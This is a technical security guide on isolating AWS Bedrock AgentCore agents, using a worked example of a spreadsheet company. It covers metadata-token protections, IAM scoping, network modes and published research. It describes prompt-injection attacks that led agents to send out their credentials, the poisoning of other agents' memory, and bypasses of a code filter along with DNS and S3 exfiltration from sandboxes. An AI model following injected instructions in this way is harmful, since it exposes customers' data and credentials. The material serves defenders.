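The service also won't issue a token if the PUT request has an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add when they forward a request.

A hop limit restricts how far the token can travel. Every network packet carries a counter, and each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one from it. When the counter reaches zero, the machine discards the packet. The counter often starts at 64, but for packets carrying the token it starts at 1 by default, so they can reach programs on the instance and no machine beyond it. EC2 customers can raise the limit, and some do for containers.

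### What the token stops

Suppose the spreadsheet agent can download a file from a link the user supplies. An attacker supplies a link to the metadata endpoint, and the agent's download function sends a GET request there. Under version 1, the reply contains the role's credentials, and the attacker gets them if the agent displays the reply. Under version 2, the service refuses the request because the request has no token, and the attacker can't add one because they control only the address.

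AWS explained its choice of a PUT request in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* (2019). Web application firewalls, like the one at Capital One, often pass requests on without adding a header, so checking for a proxy's header wouldn't catch those requests. But AWS found that the vast majority of the misconfigured firewalls it studied wouldn't relay a PUT request.

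Requiring a fixed header on every metadata request would be a simpler defence, but AWS objected that many SSRF flaws let an attacker set headers as well as the address. To get past version 2, the attacker must also change the type of request, read the reply and copy the token into a second request. AWS said these requirements protect against the vast majority of real SSRF flaws, but gave no figures.

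AgentCore's Python library had an SSRF flaw in versions 1.1.0 to 1.6.2, according to Aikido's *bedrock-agentcore is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026). The library built AWS service addresses from a region name without checking it properly, so someone who could influence that name could redirect the library's requests, including to internal addresses. If an attacker could change only the destination, version 2 of the metadata service should have kept the credentials safe, because a redirected request wouldn't have carried a metadata session token.

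| What the attacker controls | Version 1 allowed | Version 2 required |
|---|---|---|
| Only the address of a request | Can get the credentials if the reply comes back | Refused |
| The address and headers | Can get the credentials if the reply comes back | Refused, because the attacker has no token |
| The type of request, address and headers, with replies visible | Can get the credentials | Can get the credentials |
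| Code in the microVM | Can get the credentials | Can get the credentials |

Code in the microVM can request a token just as AWS's library does, and a program written by a model can send the required PUT request as easily as a GET request. Trend Micro's guide *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* is therefore misleading when it calls version 2 a vital layer of defence, "especially when running AI agents that may execute LLM-generated code". Version 2 is still worth requiring because it protects against flaws in the agent's own program.

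An attacker can also get this control through an agent's tools, without running any new code. If a general web tool lets the model choose the request method and headers, a prompt injection could lead the model to get a token and then the credentials. AWS recommends filtering addresses inside such tools to block access to local services. The spreadsheet company should block the metadata address there too, and check the destination again after every redirect.

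### Unit 42's finding on Runtime

In April 2026, Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reported that AgentCore's metadata service answered GET requests that had no token, and called this a "critical security regression". Pulchart's *Firecracker Metadata Service + NoCloud source* notes that Firecracker had already announced in release 1.1.0 that it was phasing out version 1 of its metadata service, which doesn't require a token. Cloud-init, a program that sets up new virtual machines, couldn't read its settings from Firecracker without version 1 because it didn't use a token, so Pulchart asked for changes to it. Older software of this kind is one reason providers keep version 1 available.

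The missing check mattered most on Runtime, where an SSRF flaw in the customer's agent program could have exposed the role's credentials. Unit 42 showed that the check was missing, but it didn't report finding such a flaw in a customer's agent or show that anyone had stolen credentials this way.

Requiring version 2 would not have stopped an attacker who was already running code in Code Interpreter. Unit 42 says that not requiring a token there only made the credentials easier to retrieve, though it lists version 1 as a step in its "complete attack", which also sent data out through DNS lookups.

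Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS changed the defaults on 14 February 2026, nearly two months before the report came out. The defaults a customer gets now depend on whether its account had used Runtime, Browser or Code Interpreter before the February change.

| | Account with no earlier use | Account with earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Agents deployed on Runtime since the change | Version 2 only | Version 2 only |
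| Agents deployed on Runtime before the change | None | May still accept version 1 |
| Browser and Code Interpreter | Version 2 only for new tools | Both versions by default |

Unit 42 also says that Browser and Code Interpreter offer both versions by default, but it doesn't distinguish between accounts. The table applies this statement to accounts with earlier use, which is an assumption.

A later test shows that the change offers little protection against code inside a sandbox. The test, reported on the personal blog haitmg.pl, ran a script in a Code Interpreter in Sandbox mode on 26 April 2026. The metadata service refused a request without a token, and the script recorded the service as unreachable. But the address that issues tokens answered the same script. A reviewer who tried only the first request could wrongly conclude that the credentials were out of reach.

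### What older agents must change

AWS left version 1 on for agents that customers had already deployed, but it provided a setting, `requireMMDSV2`, that makes a runtime accept only version 2. According to Trend Micro, AWS's web console didn't show the setting as of March 2026, so customers had to check it through the command line. The spreadsheet company can update its older agents as follows.

1. List the runtimes in every AWS region the company uses and read the setting for each. A value of "false" or no value at all means that the runtime still accepts version 1.
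2. Check that the agent's software supports version 2. Current AWS libraries do, but an old library or a script that requests metadata directly may stop working.
3. Check who may run commands or open shells on the agent. Agents that still accept version 1 are usually old enough that updating them may also enable commands and shells for the first time.
4. Update the runtime with the setting turned on. The update must also include the agent's existing program, role and network settings.
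5. Check every endpoint through which callers reach the agent. AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* explains that each update creates a new version of the runtime and leaves the old one unchanged. The default endpoint moves to the new version automatically, but an endpoint that the company has fixed to an old version doesn't.
6. Wait for the old sessions to finish or end them. An answer on AWS's question site, AWS re:Post's *how to delete old runtime versions in agentcore*, says that a session continues to use the version it started with.

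The fifth step is easy to miss. If the company's website calls an endpoint named "production" that is pinned to version 3 of the runtime, turning on the setting in version 4 doesn't protect the website's users.

### Controlling a browser from outside

An agent can run outside the Browser microVM and connect to it through an automation interface, which lets the agent open pages, click on things and read what appears.

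Web browser rules should help protect the metadata endpoint. A page can't send a PUT request to another site unless that site allows it, and the metadata service doesn't, so a hostile page can't get a token by itself.

BeyondTrust showed that whoever controls the browser can get around this. The automation interface can change a page's request at a point where the browser no longer applies those rules. BeyondTrust used it to make the browser's requests meet the requirements of version 2. The browser then displayed the role's credentials as an ordinary page, and BeyondTrust read them through the same interface.

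The attack requires that the browser has a role and that the attacker has permission to start a session and connect to the automation interface. The company's own agent normally has that permission, so an attacker who takes over the agent can also use the browser's role. AWS's console has a live view of browser sessions, and BeyondTrust notes that anyone allowed to watch it sees whatever the browser displays. During this attack, that would include the credentials.

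Version 2 still helps protect a browser, because opening a page sends a GET request, and version 2 requires a token that must be obtained with a PUT request. If the endpoint accepts version 1, a prompt injection may only have to persuade the agent to visit the metadata address. The credentials would then appear on the page, where the model would read them. Requiring version 2 prevents this, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has full control of the automation interface.

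### Why filtering the code fails

AWS also tried to block access to the endpoint by inspecting code before it ran. The filter in Code Interpreter, which Sonrai Security bypassed, rejected any submission containing either of two strings, one from the metadata service's address and one from the path to its data. At first, the metadata service itself seemed to be rejecting the request. The researchers suspected a filter because they reasoned that nobody would enable a metadata service only to have it reject every request.

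They got past the filter by having the program assemble the forbidden text as it ran. Encoding the text and decoding it later also worked. AWS could add more patterns to the filter, but the filter checks the program before it runs, when the complete address may not appear in it. A program can calculate the address, read it from a spreadsheet or receive it from another computer.

A submitted program often doesn't need to contain the metadata service's address. AWS's library already includes it, and in one test BeyondTrust had the library return the credentials it was using. A filter that blocked the library would also block much of the work the customer attached the role for.

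A filter can also reject harmless programs, such as one that searches a company's network records for the metadata address. It may catch a careless attempt to reach the endpoint, but an operator shouldn't rely on it when deciding which role to attach.

### Separating processes in one microVM

A stronger measure is to let the agent use the endpoint but block the programs that the model writes. The guest's kernel tracks which user account each program runs under, which is information the metadata service doesn't have. The company could run the agent under one account and the model's programs under another, and add a firewall rule in the guest that blocks the second account's requests to the metadata address.

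AWS lists local firewall rules among the protections that EC2 customers can combine with version 2. On Runtime, several conditions would have to hold.

- The model's programs must not run as root or be able to become root. Root can normally remove the firewall rule, and a flaw in the guest's kernel could give a program root access.
- The programs must not be able to read the agent's memory, or any file in which the agent has saved credentials. This rules out saving them in AgentCore's persistent storage, where file permissions have no effect.
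- The rule must also block AgentCore's platform server, because it can provide a shell.
- The agent must not fetch addresses on behalf of the programs, or it will become a confused deputy.

Removing the network route to the endpoint wouldn't be enough against root either. The guest's own routing table directs requests to the metadata service, according to Firecracker's guide, and root in the guest can normally restore a deleted route.

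Runtime wasn't designed for this arrangement. AWS says Runtime doesn't enforce file permissions because the agent is the only user in the microVM. An ordinary account usually can't add firewall rules or start programs under another account, so the company would need root to set up the separation. It could send a setup command at the start of each session, if the container allows such changes. It would have to repeat the setup whenever AgentCore started a new microVM, and keep the agent from running programs until the setup succeeded.

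The same commands can undo the separation. AWS's *Environment and Skills* says they run as root even if the customer has set the container to use an ordinary account, because that setting applies only to the agent. In AWS's words, "the IAM permission is the access gate, not the in-VM privilege level". An employee with that permission can therefore reach the endpoint despite any rules the company has added inside the microVM.

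Interactive shells appear to have fewer privileges than single commands. Classmethod's *I tried out the interactive shell feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* confirmed that a single command ran as root. In Classmethod's *I Tried Running Kiro CLI in an Interactive Shell on AgentCore Runtime*, the shell ran under an ordinary account, `agentcore-runtime-user`. But BeyondTrust found that the agent runs under an account with the same name, so a firewall rule that admits the agent would probably also admit anyone with a shell. Separate accounts can restrain the model's programs, but the company still has to control who may run commands and open shells.

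On an ordinary EC2 instance, the hop limit can provide some separation between containers. Frichette's *Introduction to the Instance Metadata Service* explains that a container on Docker's default network can't receive the token, because the packet reaches its hop limit when the instance forwards it to the container. This works only if the instance requires version 2 of the service and nobody has raised the limit. It doesn't block a container that shares the instance's own network. AgentCore customers shouldn't rely on the hop limit to separate agents on a shared instance.

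### Using a second machine

Running the model's programs on a second machine avoids most of these conditions. In a Code Interpreter without a role, the programs can have root and still cannot send requests to the metadata endpoint in the agent's microVM, because the barrier between the two microVMs is outside both guests.

The separation holds only if the agent doesn't copy its credentials into the interpreter or run returned text as a command in its own microVM. The programs also shouldn't be able to send requests through the agent. Their output can still contain a prompt injection, so the agent's web tools need address filters even though the programs run elsewhere.

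Since November 2026, AgentCore's EC2 mode has also let agents on supported instances run their own virtual machines inside a session, including small ones to sandbox code, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The customer decides how the inner machine connects to the network. Its traffic may pass through the EC2 instance, so the customer should add a rule on the instance that blocks the inner machine's requests to the instance's metadata address and other local services. Code running as root in the inner machine can't change that rule without escaping or getting software on the instance to change it.

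For the spreadsheet company, using a Code Interpreter without a role is simpler than running virtual machines on EC2 or maintaining firewall rules in every session. The company should still require version 2 of the metadata service on Runtime, because the agent's own program handles links and files from all 400 customers and could have an SSRF flaw.

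## Limiting what the role may do

The spreadsheet company can run the model's programs without a role, but it can't create an agent on Runtime without one. If an attacker gets that role's credentials despite the other measures, the role's permissions determine how much harm the attacker can do.

### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

AWS refuses a role's request unless a policy allows it. When the role and the data are in the same account, a reviewer may have to read four kinds of policy that apply to the role.

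- The role's permissions policy grants actions on particular resources.
- A permission boundary is a ceiling that an administrator sets on the role. It grants nothing itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends one for every agent role, because the ceiling still applies if somebody later adds permissions to the role.
- A session policy is a limit that a program can set when it assumes the role. It applies only to the temporary credentials the program receives that time.
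- An organisation-wide policy, which AWS calls a service control policy, limits what identities in a company's accounts can do. It doesn't grant anything either. It has no effect in the organisation's management account, which is therefore a bad place to run agents.

Let R be the set of requests that the role's permissions policy allows, and let B, S and O be the sets that the boundary, the session policy and the organisation-wide policy allow. Let D be everything that any policy explicitly denies. The role can then make the requests in

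(R ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

which means those that are in all four sets and not in D. If nobody has set a boundary or a session policy, that term drops out.

Explicitly denying the role access to a file is stronger than leaving the file out of the role's policy. If the file is only left out, someone can attach another policy that allows access to it. According to AWS, no policy can override an explicit denial.

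Within one account, a bucket's own policy can also give a role access that the role's policy doesn't mention, so R has to include those grants.

#### A small worked policy

Suppose the spreadsheet company's bucket is called `sales-files`, and every file name starts with the customer's number and a slash. Customers' spreadsheets are in a folder called `uploads`, and the agent's results go in another folder. The company has a role for opening these files, with this policy:

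```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-files/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::sales-files/*/uploads/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the role read and write every file in the bucket. The second stops it from overwriting anything a customer has uploaded.

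An administrator has set a permission boundary that allows only S3 requests. Customer A is number 4 and customer B is number 40. When a user at A asks for an analysis, the company's server assumes the role with a session policy that allows reading and writing only files whose names start with `4/`. Later, a developer attaches another policy that allows the role to read stored secrets. The organisation-wide policy allows all the requests below.

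| Request made with A's credentials | Role's policies | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's June upload | Allow | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Save a new result for A | Allow | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Overwrite A's June upload | Deny | Allows | Allows | Fails |
| Read B's June upload | Allow | Allows | Doesn't allow | Fails |
| Read a stored secret | Allow | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | Fails |

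The session policy alone would have blocked the last request, but the boundary also protects any session that the server starts without a session policy.

The slash in `4/*` limits the session policy to customer 4's files. Without it, the pattern `4*` would also match customers 40 to 49 and 400, and A's session could open the files of 12 customers, including B.

### From 400,000 files to 1,000

If hostile code gets this role's credentials, a session policy limits it to reading A's 1,000 files instead of all 400,000.

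Those 1,000 files are still exposed, because the agent needs them for its work. S3 allows the same read whether a program uses the file to draw a chart or sends it to an attacker. The explicit denial protects A's uploads from damage, but hostile code could still overwrite earlier results.

If the server can determine that an analysis needs only the June file, it can write a session policy that allows access to that file alone. A pre-signed link would be a simpler way to do this.

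The 400-fold figure applies to hostile code in one session. An attacker who plants instructions in one of A's spreadsheets gets only A's files. If the attacker instead takes over a package that every session loads, the malicious code would receive a different customer's credentials in each session. Narrow credentials would slow this theft but not stop it, because the code could have copied all 400,000 files by the time all 400 customers had used the agent.

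Counting files also leaves out other permissions. A role that can open only 1,000 files is still very dangerous if it can also assume an administrator's role.

### What the agent's own role needs

If other software handles the files, the agent's role on Runtime needs few permissions. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives a sample role for an agent that opens no customer data. The role can download a container image, write logs and performance data, obtain identity tokens and call language models, which is still broader access than one agent needs.

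- The role can download any container image in the account and region. The company should name the agent's own repository instead. An agent that the company deploys as a code archive doesn't need this permission, and AWS leaves it out of the sample for such agents.
- The role can write to the logs of every agent on Runtime in the region, so hostile code could add false entries to another agent's log.
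- The role can obtain an identity token for any user ID it supplies as plain text. AWS advises customers to deny this explicitly if their users always log in with signed tokens, but the permission is in the sample.
- The role can call any of the language models available to the account, and hostile code could run up a bill on the most expensive one.

AWS suggests starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. It also recommends IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that drafts a policy from records of what a role has done. The tool can reveal permissions that an agent never uses, but it can't identify the limit the spreadsheet company needs most, which is on the files each session can open. Over a few months the agent will have opened files belonging to all 400 customers, so the records will make it look as if the agent needs the whole bucket, even though no single session does.

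AWS also warns against adding permissions whenever an agent reports an access error. If a hostile program tries and fails to open the billing database, a developer in a hurry might clear the error by granting access.

### Narrowing permissions for each session

AgentCore Runtime doesn't limit what the role may do for the customer, and the other AgentCore components probably don't either. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, customers attach the role when they create a runtime, harness, browser or code interpreter, and all code running inside that resource then acts as the role.

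AWS recommends setting broad limits on the role, setting limits for a single operation in a session policy, and deriving user-specific limits from the user's login token. On AgentCore, the customer has to build the last two.

A developer can have the agent assume a narrower role inside the microVM before it opens any files. This helps against honest mistakes, such as a wrong customer number, but not against hostile code, which can ignore the narrow credentials and get the broad ones from the metadata endpoint. The company therefore has to narrow the credentials outside the sandbox, and there are two main ways to do so.

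#### One role for each customer

The company could create 400 roles, each limited to one customer's files. Since AgentCore attaches a role to a whole interpreter or runtime, the company would also need 400 interpreters or runtimes.

The endpoint in A's microVM would then return credentials that work only for A's files, and the AWS library would renew them automatically during a long analysis. The logs would also record which customer's role made each request. But the server would have to choose the right interpreter every time, and a mistake would give one customer access to another's files.

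Every new customer needs a new role and a new interpreter, so the company would probably automate their creation. The automation would need permission to create roles and attach them to sandboxes, which would make it a valuable target for attackers. An administrator can reduce this risk by letting it create only roles that have a particular permission boundary.

#### Credentials that the server has already narrowed

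The company could instead keep one role for the files and one interpreter with no role.

1. The server identifies customer A from the user's login.
2. It assumes the file role with a session policy that allows only A's files.
3. It starts a session in the interpreter and passes in the temporary credentials.
4. The program uses them to open A's files. The metadata endpoint has no others to offer.

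Adding a customer doesn't require a new role, and the server can make the limits as narrow as the task allows. But the credentials don't renew automatically. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, so the server may have to pass in new credentials during a long job.

The file role should trust only the server. If the agent's role on Runtime could also assume the file role, hostile code there could assume it without a session policy and access the whole bucket.

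The server could similarly omit the session policy by mistake, which would give the program credentials for all 400,000 files. Session tags are safer in this respect. A session tag is a label, such as a customer number, that the server attaches when it assumes the role. The role's policy can allow only files whose names start with the number in the tag. If the server omits the tag, the policy matches no files, and the analysis fails without exposing any data. The server can still attach the wrong number, so it has to take the number from the login and never from the model.

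Narrowed credentials with a session tag are the better choice for 400 customers. A company with three large customers might reasonably prefer three roles, which are easier to inspect and need no code to hand out credentials.

### The invoker rule

AWS advises customers to give an execution role "equal or fewer privileges than the principals who can invoke it". A principal is any identity that can make requests, such as an employee's account or another role. The rule exists because someone who can run code in a sandbox can use its role, as Sonrai Security and BeyondTrust showed.

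The rule must hold for each invoker separately. Suppose the spreadsheet company's Code Interpreter has a role that can read and write all 400,000 files, and three identities can submit code to it.

| Who can submit code | Own access to the files | What the interpreter adds |
|---|---|---|
| The company's server | Read and write | Nothing |
| A data engineer | Read only | Writing to 400,000 files |
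| An analyst | None | Reading and writing 400,000 files |

The server complies with the rule, but the engineer and the analyst break it. To satisfy the rule without changing who can submit code, the company would have to limit the role to permissions that all three already have. The analyst has no access to the files, so the role couldn't have any either. It's more practical to let only the server submit code, and the role could then stay as it is.

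A company can break the rule without changing the role. If an administrator adds five new analysts to a group that can use the interpreter, they all gain access to the files, even though nobody has edited a policy that mentions the bucket. A reviewer therefore has to check the role against the list of invokers whenever either changes.

On Runtime, the company can restrict who invokes the agent with a policy on the agent itself. AWS checks the policies on both the runtime and the endpoint through which callers reach it, and an explicit denial in either policy blocks the call. The company could use such a denial to stop everyone except its deployment staff from running commands.

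Following the rule doesn't protect the company's customers from one another, because the server makes all their requests and has access to everything.

Other agents can be invokers too. A customer-support agent should be able to submit code to a finance agent's interpreter only if the support agent's role already has every permission that the interpreter has. It shouldn't have those permissions, so the company should block the call.

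### Agent God Mode

AWS's starter toolkit broke this rule in the roles it created automatically, a feature AWS advertised as "Instant Setup". The roles' policy used wildcards instead of naming the agent's own resources, so the roles could reach every agent in the account, which Unit 42 called "Agent God Mode".

An attacker who controlled one agent could reach other agents' conversation histories and interpreters, and could download container images unrelated to AgentCore. The role could also invoke any other agent directly, so an agent meant to answer harmless questions could send instructions to one with much greater powers.

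Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS said the next day that it was investigating, requested more details on 14 December and provided clarifications on 28 January 2026. It conceded that the roles had a "flat permission structure" and gave agents more access than they needed. Unit 42's findings became public in April 2026.

The security company Mitigant reproduced the attack with two of its own agents, using a tool it sells. Torkura (2026) reports in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that the test took about four minutes, most of it spent setting up the agents, and that the attack itself took less than a minute. The victim's conversation history contained revenue figures and passwords that looked usable, but Mitigant had created the victim for the test, so this doesn't show what real companies keep there. The test does confirm that the permissions worked as written.

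Customers can fix each permission by naming the resource that the agent actually uses.

| Permission | Scope in the toolkit's role | Scope for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Download container images | Every repository | The agent's own repository |
| Read and write conversation memory | Every agent's memory | The agent's own memory |
| Run code in an interpreter | Every interpreter | The interpreter the agent uses |
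| Invoke agents | Every agent | None, or a short list of named agents |

The third column separates agents from one another but not the users of a single agent. The spreadsheet agent serves all 400 customers, so if it keeps their conversations in a single memory store, hostile code in A's session could read what B's users asked last week. The company has to narrow the permission for the memory store by customer, as it does for the files.

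Torkura says that AWS now tells customers to move from the starter toolkit to the newer AgentCore CLI. However, AWS warns that the policies the CLI generates also grant broad access and aren't suitable for production.

### AgentCorruption

Unit 42 began with an agent it already controlled. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security products for AI agents, showed how an outsider might gain that control. Its "AgentCorruption" attack, published on 8 October 2026, began with one chat message and ended with access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

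Cornelißen describes the steps.

1. The researchers built a simple agent and gave it a ready-made tool for sending web requests.
2. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch its credentials from the metadata endpoint and send them to the researchers' server. The agent did so. A tool for running shell commands worked just as well.
3. They used the credentials on their own computer, outside AWS.
4. The agent had AWS's default role, which let them list the other agents, download their images and invoke internal agents that were never meant to be public. They could also read private conversations and retrieve stored keys for outside services.
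5. They added entries to other agents' long-term memory. These told the agents to visit a web address before each answer and follow the instructions there.

The last step is the hardest to undo. The stolen credentials expire after some hours, but an agent with a poisoned memory keeps following the attacker's instructions, and its users have no reason to distrust it. Narrowing the role afterwards doesn't remove the false entries from its memory.

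Zenity Labs' *Security Research* describes the default role as an "entry point to the entire region". The researchers did not reach other AWS customers, although the phrase could suggest that they did. Zenity says in its press release that the attack stayed within one account.

#### The dispute and the dates

Zenity Labs blames AWS's design, writing that the "isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". An AWS spokesperson said the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS closed the first of Zenity's two reports as "informative", meaning it didn't consider the finding a vulnerability.

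AWS is right that nothing broke out of a microVM, and the attack needed an agent that would send any request a stranger asked for. A public agent with only a sales tool would not have given the researchers that opening. But AWS wrote the default role, which let an attacker who took over one agent take over all the others. Cornelißen points out that a narrow role would have confined the damage to the first agent.

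| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the starter toolkit's roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity Labs reports that an agent can be made to fetch its credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity Labs reports the default role |
| 14 February 2026 | AWS makes newly deployed agents require version 2 of the metadata service |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity Labs that it is working on the cause |
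| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity Labs' first report |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity Labs finds the default role unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity Labs finds that AWS has narrowed the role |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity Labs publishes its findings |

AWS changed the default role at least five months after Zenity Labs's January report, and possibly more than eight months after it, but Zenity doesn't know the exact date. By 29 September, the role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets, and AWS had narrowed several other permissions. A customer following AWS's own advice would have set the same limits. AWS had described the toolkit's broad roles as a convenience for testing, but it could evidently give new customers a safer default.

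Older agents may still have the broad permissions. AWS's console creates the default role and its policy inside the customer's account, so a change to AWS's template probably doesn't alter existing copies. The spreadsheet company should look for roles whose names start with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreRuntimeDefaultServiceRole-` (from the console) or `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime-` (from the starter toolkit). It should replace their policies with narrower ones and check any agent memory that the old roles could write to.

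### An identity for each agent

AWS announced IAM for agents at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman thinks companies need a new "foundation for the agentic era". Under the new system, every agent and every sub-agent it starts will get a verifiable identity and its own credentials. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) quotes AWS as promising that an agent will get "no more access than the person it's working for".

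That goes further than the invoker rule because it compares each agent's access with that of the person it is currently helping. The invoker rule compares the role with whoever can call the agent, which for the spreadsheet company is its own server. If AWS enforced the new principle for every session, hostile code in A's microVM would get only the access that A's user has, and the company wouldn't need its own system of session policies and tags.

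It isn't clear that AWS will do this for people outside the customer's company. An employee usually has an identity that AWS can check, but the spreadsheet company's users have accounts only on its website. AWS would have to accept the website's login tokens and know which files each user may open. AWS hasn't explained how the new identities relate to existing roles and policies, or given a price or date for general release.

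AWS offers a central directory of agent identities in AgentCore Identity, but an agent's execution role still determines what it can do in S3. These identities will make agents with broad roles less dangerous only if they replace those roles, a view KBY Technologies shares.

An agent and its sub-agents would need separate sandboxes for separate identities to keep them apart. If they run in the same microVM and each can get credentials there, hostile code in one may be able to take the others' credentials, as it can on a shared EC2 instance.

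In the meantime, customers can give each agent its own role. KBY Technologies recommends listing every workload that calls a model through Amazon Bedrock, recording the role it uses and looking for roles that several workloads share.

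## Limiting where credentials can be used and sent

If hostile code gets the role's credentials, the spreadsheet company can still try to keep them from leaving the sandbox or make them useless outside it. Restricting the network helps keep them inside, but the sandbox has to return its results, and the credentials can leave with those results. To make stolen credentials useless elsewhere, AWS has to check where each request comes from.

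### AgentCore's network modes

AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* lists three network modes for a Code Interpreter.

- In Public mode, code can connect to the whole internet.
- In Sandbox mode, code can use S3, according to AWS's *Resource management*, but can't connect to the wider internet.
- In VPC mode, the interpreter joins a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the customer controls inside AWS. Code can connect only to what that network allows.

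According to Classmethod's *AgentCore Runtime VPC Mode Network Requirements Summary*, Runtime has only public and VPC modes. The company can therefore run model-written programs in Sandbox mode by sending them to a Code Interpreter, but it can't run the agent itself in that mode.

### Output

A program can return its output to the caller in any network mode. Sonrai Security used this to get credentials out of an interpreter in Sandbox mode, with code that read them from the metadata endpoint and printed them. The interpreter then returned the printed text to the caller.

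Whether this helps an attacker depends on who receives the output. An employee who is allowed to submit code gets it directly. A user who has tricked the agent gets it if the agent repeats it in the chat. If an attacker has planted instructions in a spreadsheet that a user at customer A uploads, the output goes to that user instead. The attacker then needs the agent to send the credentials on, perhaps through a web tool, or needs another way to get them out of the interpreter.

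The company's server could search results for anything that looks like a key. This would catch accidental leaks, but hostile code can encode credentials to avoid detection. The server could also accept results only in a fixed format, such as a list of regions and totals. That would make theft slower and harder, although a program can still hide text in the numbers.

Credentials can become more useful once they leave the sandbox. Sonrai's code couldn't reach one AWS service from inside the interpreter, but Sonrai called that service from its own computer using the printed credentials.

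### Storage

Sandbox mode allows access to S3 so that programs can open files, but it doesn't limit them to the customer's own buckets. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that code in the interpreter could read and write public buckets belonging to another organisation, and could use private buckets if the attacker supplied pre-signed links. Neither method needed an execution role.

Sonrai then used a bucket as a two-way channel. A program in the interpreter checked the bucket for instructions, carried them out and uploaded the results. The attacker first had to get that program into the interpreter, which Sonrai did with a malicious file and an application vulnerable to prompt injection.

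This affects even the safer design in which the company copies A's June file into an interpreter with no role. The program has no credentials to steal, but it can upload the file to an attacker's bucket.

AWS can't easily close this route because, as Sonrai concedes, it doesn't know which buckets each customer needs. In VPC mode, customers can close it themselves by connecting the network to S3 through a VPC endpoint, a private connection to an AWS service, and attaching a policy that lists the allowed requests. If the spreadsheet company's policy allows only `sales-files`, uploads to other buckets through that connection fail, even if the attacker supplies a valid link.

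An agent on Runtime needs a slightly wider policy. AWS stores container images and code archives in its own buckets, and an agent in VPC mode has to read from one of them. Persistent session storage requires access to another bucket. If the company allows only its own bucket, the agent may not start.

An endpoint policy also covers only the requests that pass through that endpoint. If the VPC has a route to the internet, code can upload the file to an ordinary web server instead. Some AWS services can move data for a role that has permission to use them. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* warns that Athena, a service for querying stored data, can write to a bucket regardless of who owns it. The code would only have to contact Athena, which would write the data from outside the company's network.

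### Name lookups

Programs use DNS to look up a website's network address, and the owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names within it. A program that can't open a connection can therefore send data to the domain's owner by looking up a name that contains the data. The owner will find the data in the server's log and can send data back in the answer.

#### The reports of March and April 2026

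BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) demonstrated this from Sandbox mode, in a setting much like the spreadsheet company's. A spreadsheet contained hidden instructions, and the model wrote a program that followed them. The program exchanged messages with BeyondTrust's server through DNS, sending its output in pieces of up to 60 characters.

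BeyondTrust used this channel to get an interactive command line inside the microVM, then listed the account's buckets and copied out files of invented customer records, keys and revenue figures. The theft was possible only if the interpreter's role allowed access to those files, but the network restrictions didn't prevent it.

Unit 42 examined the same mode and published its findings three weeks after BeyondTrust. The researchers inferred from the log-upload link in the metadata service that the microVM could look up S3's address, then found that it could also look up outside addresses. Their published test sent only a harmless phrase, so BeyondTrust's demonstration is better evidence of what an attacker could have stolen.

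AWS said in response to BeyondTrust that Sandbox mode allowed DNS so that programs could use S3, and it recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. Access to S3 does not explain why code needed to look up an attacker's domain. AWS blocked such lookups on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published. BeyondTrust added the news to its article but left in the original advice, which says that Sandbox mode still allows them. Sonrai has since confirmed that they fail.

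Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the case showed that network perimeters are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. AWS's fix suggests that his claim is too strong, since a perimeter can block DNS once its designers anticipate that route. But Sonrai's work on S3 shows that another route can easily remain open.

#### The test of 26 April

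Eleven days after the fix, Gebala compared the modes using a custom interpreter in each (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). The same test, on haitmg.pl, also examined the metadata service. Gebala tried VPC mode with and without Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS product that filters DNS lookups.

| Network mode | Can look up outside names | Can connect to the internet | Can connect to S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
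| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Yes | No | No, because Gebala hadn't added an S3 endpoint |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | No | No | No, for the same reason |

Only VPC mode, which AWS recommends for complete isolation, still leaked DNS lookups. Gebala's VPC had no route to the internet, but AWS provides each VPC with a DNS service that looks up outside names. Code in the VPC could use this service even though it couldn't connect to the addresses it received.

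Gebala didn't set up a server to receive stolen data, so the test shows only that lookups of outside names succeeded, but that is strong evidence of a gap. AWS advised Unit 42 that customers in VPC mode can use the DNS firewall to stop data theft through DNS lookups. When Gebala added the firewall and allowed only names under `amazonaws.com`, lookups of other names failed. The basic filter costs $0.60 per million lookups, so price is a poor reason to omit it.

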